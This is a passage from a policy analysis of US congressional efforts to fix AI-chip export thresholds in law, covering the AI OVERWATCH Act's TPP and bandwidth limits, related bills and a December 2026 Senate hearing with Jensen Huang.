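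Computer makers said the procedure always left the threshold behind the market, while GAO thought the reports were not thorough enough. In 2002, GAO examined the report behind the increase to 190,000 MTOPS and found that it did not fully address the points Congress had listed. For example, it did not consider that countries of concern would now be able to buy computers they had struggled to build. GAO had also warned in 2000 that buyers could get around the limit by linking many uncontrolled computers, much as they can now with AI chips.

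The 1997 law delayed increases and put some reasons on record, but it never stopped one.

### What Congress gets under ECRA

Section 4821 of title 50, which also contains the exemption from public comment, requires the President to give the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advance notice of any proposed amendment to the EAR. The notice must explain the amendment's intent and rationale. The section sets no minimum notice period, so a notice sent the day before publication would seem to be enough. The notice also need not analyze military uses or what foreign competitors sell.

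Section 4821 requires BIS to tell the congressional committees about amendments to the regulations. It apparently did not apply when BIS restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025, or when BIS announced a month later that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, because neither action amended the regulations.

Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn a new rule by joint resolution, and for a limited time a minority in the Senate cannot block the vote. But the President can veto the resolution and will rarely agree to overturn a rule that his own administration has just issued. Congress has not overturned any of the chip rules this way. The act's main effect on them has been GAO's decision in May 2026 that BIS should have sent Congress the announcement about the Diffusion Rule.

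The Diffusion Rule was the best candidate for such a resolution because BIS issued it days before a new president took office. A resolution would have removed the rule outright and spared exporters eighteen months of doubt. It would also have barred BIS from issuing a rule in substantially the same form without a new law, which might have complicated the replacement BIS was promising.

### The numbers in the AI OVERWATCH Act

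The most important of the new bills would put performance thresholds into ECRA itself. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with two Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. It divides data center chips into two groups:

| Group | A chip belongs if it meets any one of these | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800; TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6; TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2; memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s; interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s; or 1,700 GB/s for the two together | License, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
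| Restricted | TPP of 21,000; TPP of 1,600 with a density of 21; or any of the three TPP and density tests above, if the chip first went on sale after January 1, 2026 | BIS must refuse |

The bill takes its TPP and density figures for covered chips from the 2023 rule. Its bandwidth figures are the ones Intel reportedly gave its Chinese clients in April 2025. If the bill became law in this form, the bandwidth figures would be public and a startup could look them up. The H20 would also need a license under a public law instead of a private letter.

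The 21,000 figure comes from the January 2026 rule, so Congress would make permanent a number that BIS has not publicly justified. The density limit of 21 is just above the H200's 19.4 or so, which keeps the H200 out of the restricted group, but smaller chips made with newer technology could still fall into it.

The test based on a chip's sale date would do more to limit Nvidia and AMD. It would restrict a chip that goes on sale in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000, while BIS could still license the H200, which is three times as powerful. That makes little sense as a measure of danger, but it would prevent companies from designing ever better chips to fit under a TPP of 21,000. A one-die Blackwell, which the January rule arguably leaves open to licensing, would fail this test. A new chip like the H20 would pass because its TPP and density are both low enough, so Nvidia could still seek a license to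 sell it.

The April text also leaves a gap by excluding every chip that is not designed or marketed for data centers. BIS excludes such chips only if their TPP is below 4,800. A fast gaming card like the RTX 4090 would therefore be controlled by BIS but not by the statute, and BIS could lift that control without asking Congress.

### Who could still change the numbers

In the April text, BIS could not touch the statutory thresholds until 24 months after the Secretary of Commerce sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". If the strategy arrived in March 2027, the earliest change would be in March 2029. BIS would then have to:

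- find that the change does no harm to national security,
- consult the two committees and update the strategy at least 30 days before the change takes effect, and
- win a majority vote in the Operating Committee for Export Policy, where several departments settle disputes over licenses.

BIS also could not loosen the limits by redefining the terms, because the bill requires TPP and performance density to be calculated as they were in 3A090 on January 1, 2026. The House version, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), has the same clause.

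These limits would mostly restrict BIS's ability to loosen controls. The bill would leave the agency's general powers in place, so it could still tighten 3A090 immediately, and any chip it added would automatically count as covered. The exception is that "trusted" American companies could send covered chips to their own data centers outside China and the other D:5 countries without the licenses that sections 742.6 and 744.23 require. Before writing the rules for this exemption, BIS would have to ask the public what standards these companies should meet. The exemption does not mention section 744.24, the remote access control, which BIS added seven months later.

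Officials could still approve sales of covered chips, but they would have to document much more. At least 30 days before granting a license, BIS would have to send the committees the application, the buyer's name, the quantity and a set of certifications. One certification is that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance. Commerce probably could not certify this for Tencent or Alibaba, because both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Another is that the sale will not reduce America's lead in installed computing power, a condition that almost any large sale would fail if it were read literally.

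The April text would also have cancelled existing licenses and required BIS to refuse every application for a covered chip until 14 days after the strategy reached Congress. It set no deadline for the strategy, so the Secretary could have finished it quickly to let sales resume or delayed it for years to block them.

The committees would see proposed sales in advance, but the Senate text gives them no special power to stop one. Under the original House bill, Congress would have 30 days to block a license with a joint resolution of disapproval, as it can with arms sales, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The 30-day delay and the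 written reasons would probably matter more than the vote.

### Bills on customers, location and remote access

An earlier attempt to limit BIS's discretion, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Chipmakers seeking a license would have had to certify that American buyers came first, according to a client note on Mondaq. They also could not have offered foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). BIS could not have approved a sale to China while an American order was waiting.

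Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the final defense bill. BIS later included the measure's main idea as a condition in its January 2026 rule. Because the condition was set by regulation, BIS can remove it.

The Chip Security Act deals with where chips go after they are sold. It sets no performance limit, so it would not reduce BIS's power over TPP. According to the December account in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed Bloomberg's reporting, Commerce would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An amendment by Representative Bill Huizenga would have made Commerce first assess, in "robust consultation with the public", which technical methods could reliably verify a chip's location, but it left the form of that consultation to the Secretary.

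Congress has considered giving BIS more power over remote access. Representative Mike Lawler's June 2026 amendment would have let the agency control remote access directly while leaving it free to raise or lower its threshold of 12,000,000. The defense package negotiated in December also includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. If that language sets a number or requires a license, BIS could no longer drop the November control on its own.

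A third bill in the package, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines. It would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions.

### The defense bill in December 2026

Legislators attach measures like these to the annual defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House approved its fiscal 2027 version in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month the three chip bills, which had support in both parties, went into the Senate's version. But Democrats were blocking debate on that version because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks's office reposted.

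By then, the negotiators had softened the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to the news item, the change shortened a ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. Senator Jim Banks' office said in a press release, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the new version "codifies" the January 2026 rule. The new version also requires Commerce to certify that a sale of less advanced chips will not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity or give unauthorized parties remote access.

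Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and wrote that its text could appear within days. Congress still had to pass the package as of December 5, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought likely by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

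### The hearing on December 3

Jensen Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. He said he probably became aware around 2025 that smugglers might be getting some Nvidia chips into China. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, and McGuire called his answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia could not answer for its customers' customers.

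Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists the year before to fight his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it". That evening, in PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), Banks accused Huang of dismissing warnings about national security.

The affair also exposed a gap that the April bill would not close. McGuire wrote that Megaspeed had bought much of its equipment from Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, and that companies can sell chips to Aivres without a license because it is in the United States. The bill requires a license for exports and for transfers within foreign countries, so it would not cover a sale in California.

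Huang could tell senators about Nvidia's customers, but only the government can explain why it chose a TPP of 21,000 or approved 879,000 chips for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify publicly on December 17. The Senate Banking Committee issued a subpoena after a dispute over when and how he would appear, according to *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (Carter, 2026), though it reportedly applies only if he fails to come. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants both committees to question him together, according to *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

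### A fixed floor or a free hand

Supporters of a statutory limit want to prevent another sudden relaxation like the government's 2025 reversal on the H20, which no law prohibited. McGuire argues that writing the Blackwell ban into law would prevent "future backsliding". Officials made H200 exports possible less than two years after the chip went on sale, whereas the B200 would be more than three years old by the end of an 18-month ban that began in December 2026.

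Warren said at the hearing that all three bills aim to keep the chips and the equipment to make them out of China, and to tag any chip that leaves the United States. Republicans such as Banks make the same case by saying the bill reinforces Trump's own policy. That argument is politically useful, but it omits the bill's main effect, which is that Trump would have to ask Congress before changing his policy on Blackwell chips, something he can now do alone.

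Opposition has come mostly from industry and people close to the White House. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry, and should leave the chip measures out of the defense bill. Lawfare reported that the White House's AI czar had criticized the House bill and conservative influencers had attacked it, even though a Republican committee chairman was leading the push for it. Lawfare described the dispute as part of a larger struggle over whether Congress or the president controls export policy. As of July 2026, the administration had not publicly stated its views on the three bills.

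The best argument for discretion is that statutes become outdated as technology improves. The 1997 law covered a desktop computer within two years. The date test in the April bill could have a similar effect on data center products. Nvidia's L4, a small card that companies use to run trained models, already exceeds a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. By 2029, few new data center processors of this kind would be slow enough to pass, and BIS could not license the rest for China, however ordinary they had become.

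A fixed number can also be too weak. The chip Nvidia was reportedly preparing in 2025, with 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, would fall just below the bill's limit. BIS could respond to it within days under its general powers, because the bill sets only a minimum level of control. The main risk of an outdated statute is therefore that it blocks harmless sales. That costs chipmakers money and may help Huawei, but it is less worrying than a law that stopped BIS from closing a gap.

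Discretion also helps a president negotiate. Offering China better chips may secure something valuable in return, such as access to rare earths. But limits set by Congress can help too, because Chinese negotiators have no reason to ask a president for something only Congress can give. Which advantage is worth more depends on whether the chips are something to trade or what the controls exist to protect. The government treated the H20 as both within four months.

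The 1997 law suggests a compromise that the current bills only partly adopt. It required the President to report and wait before raising a threshold, but not before lowering one. Tightening often has to be fast because buyers stockpile. Relaxing a control can almost always wait 60 days, and a report on what the newly available chips could do would help Congress judge the change. After the 24-month freeze, the April bill would instead require the same 30-day period and committee vote for changes to the statutory numbers in either direction.
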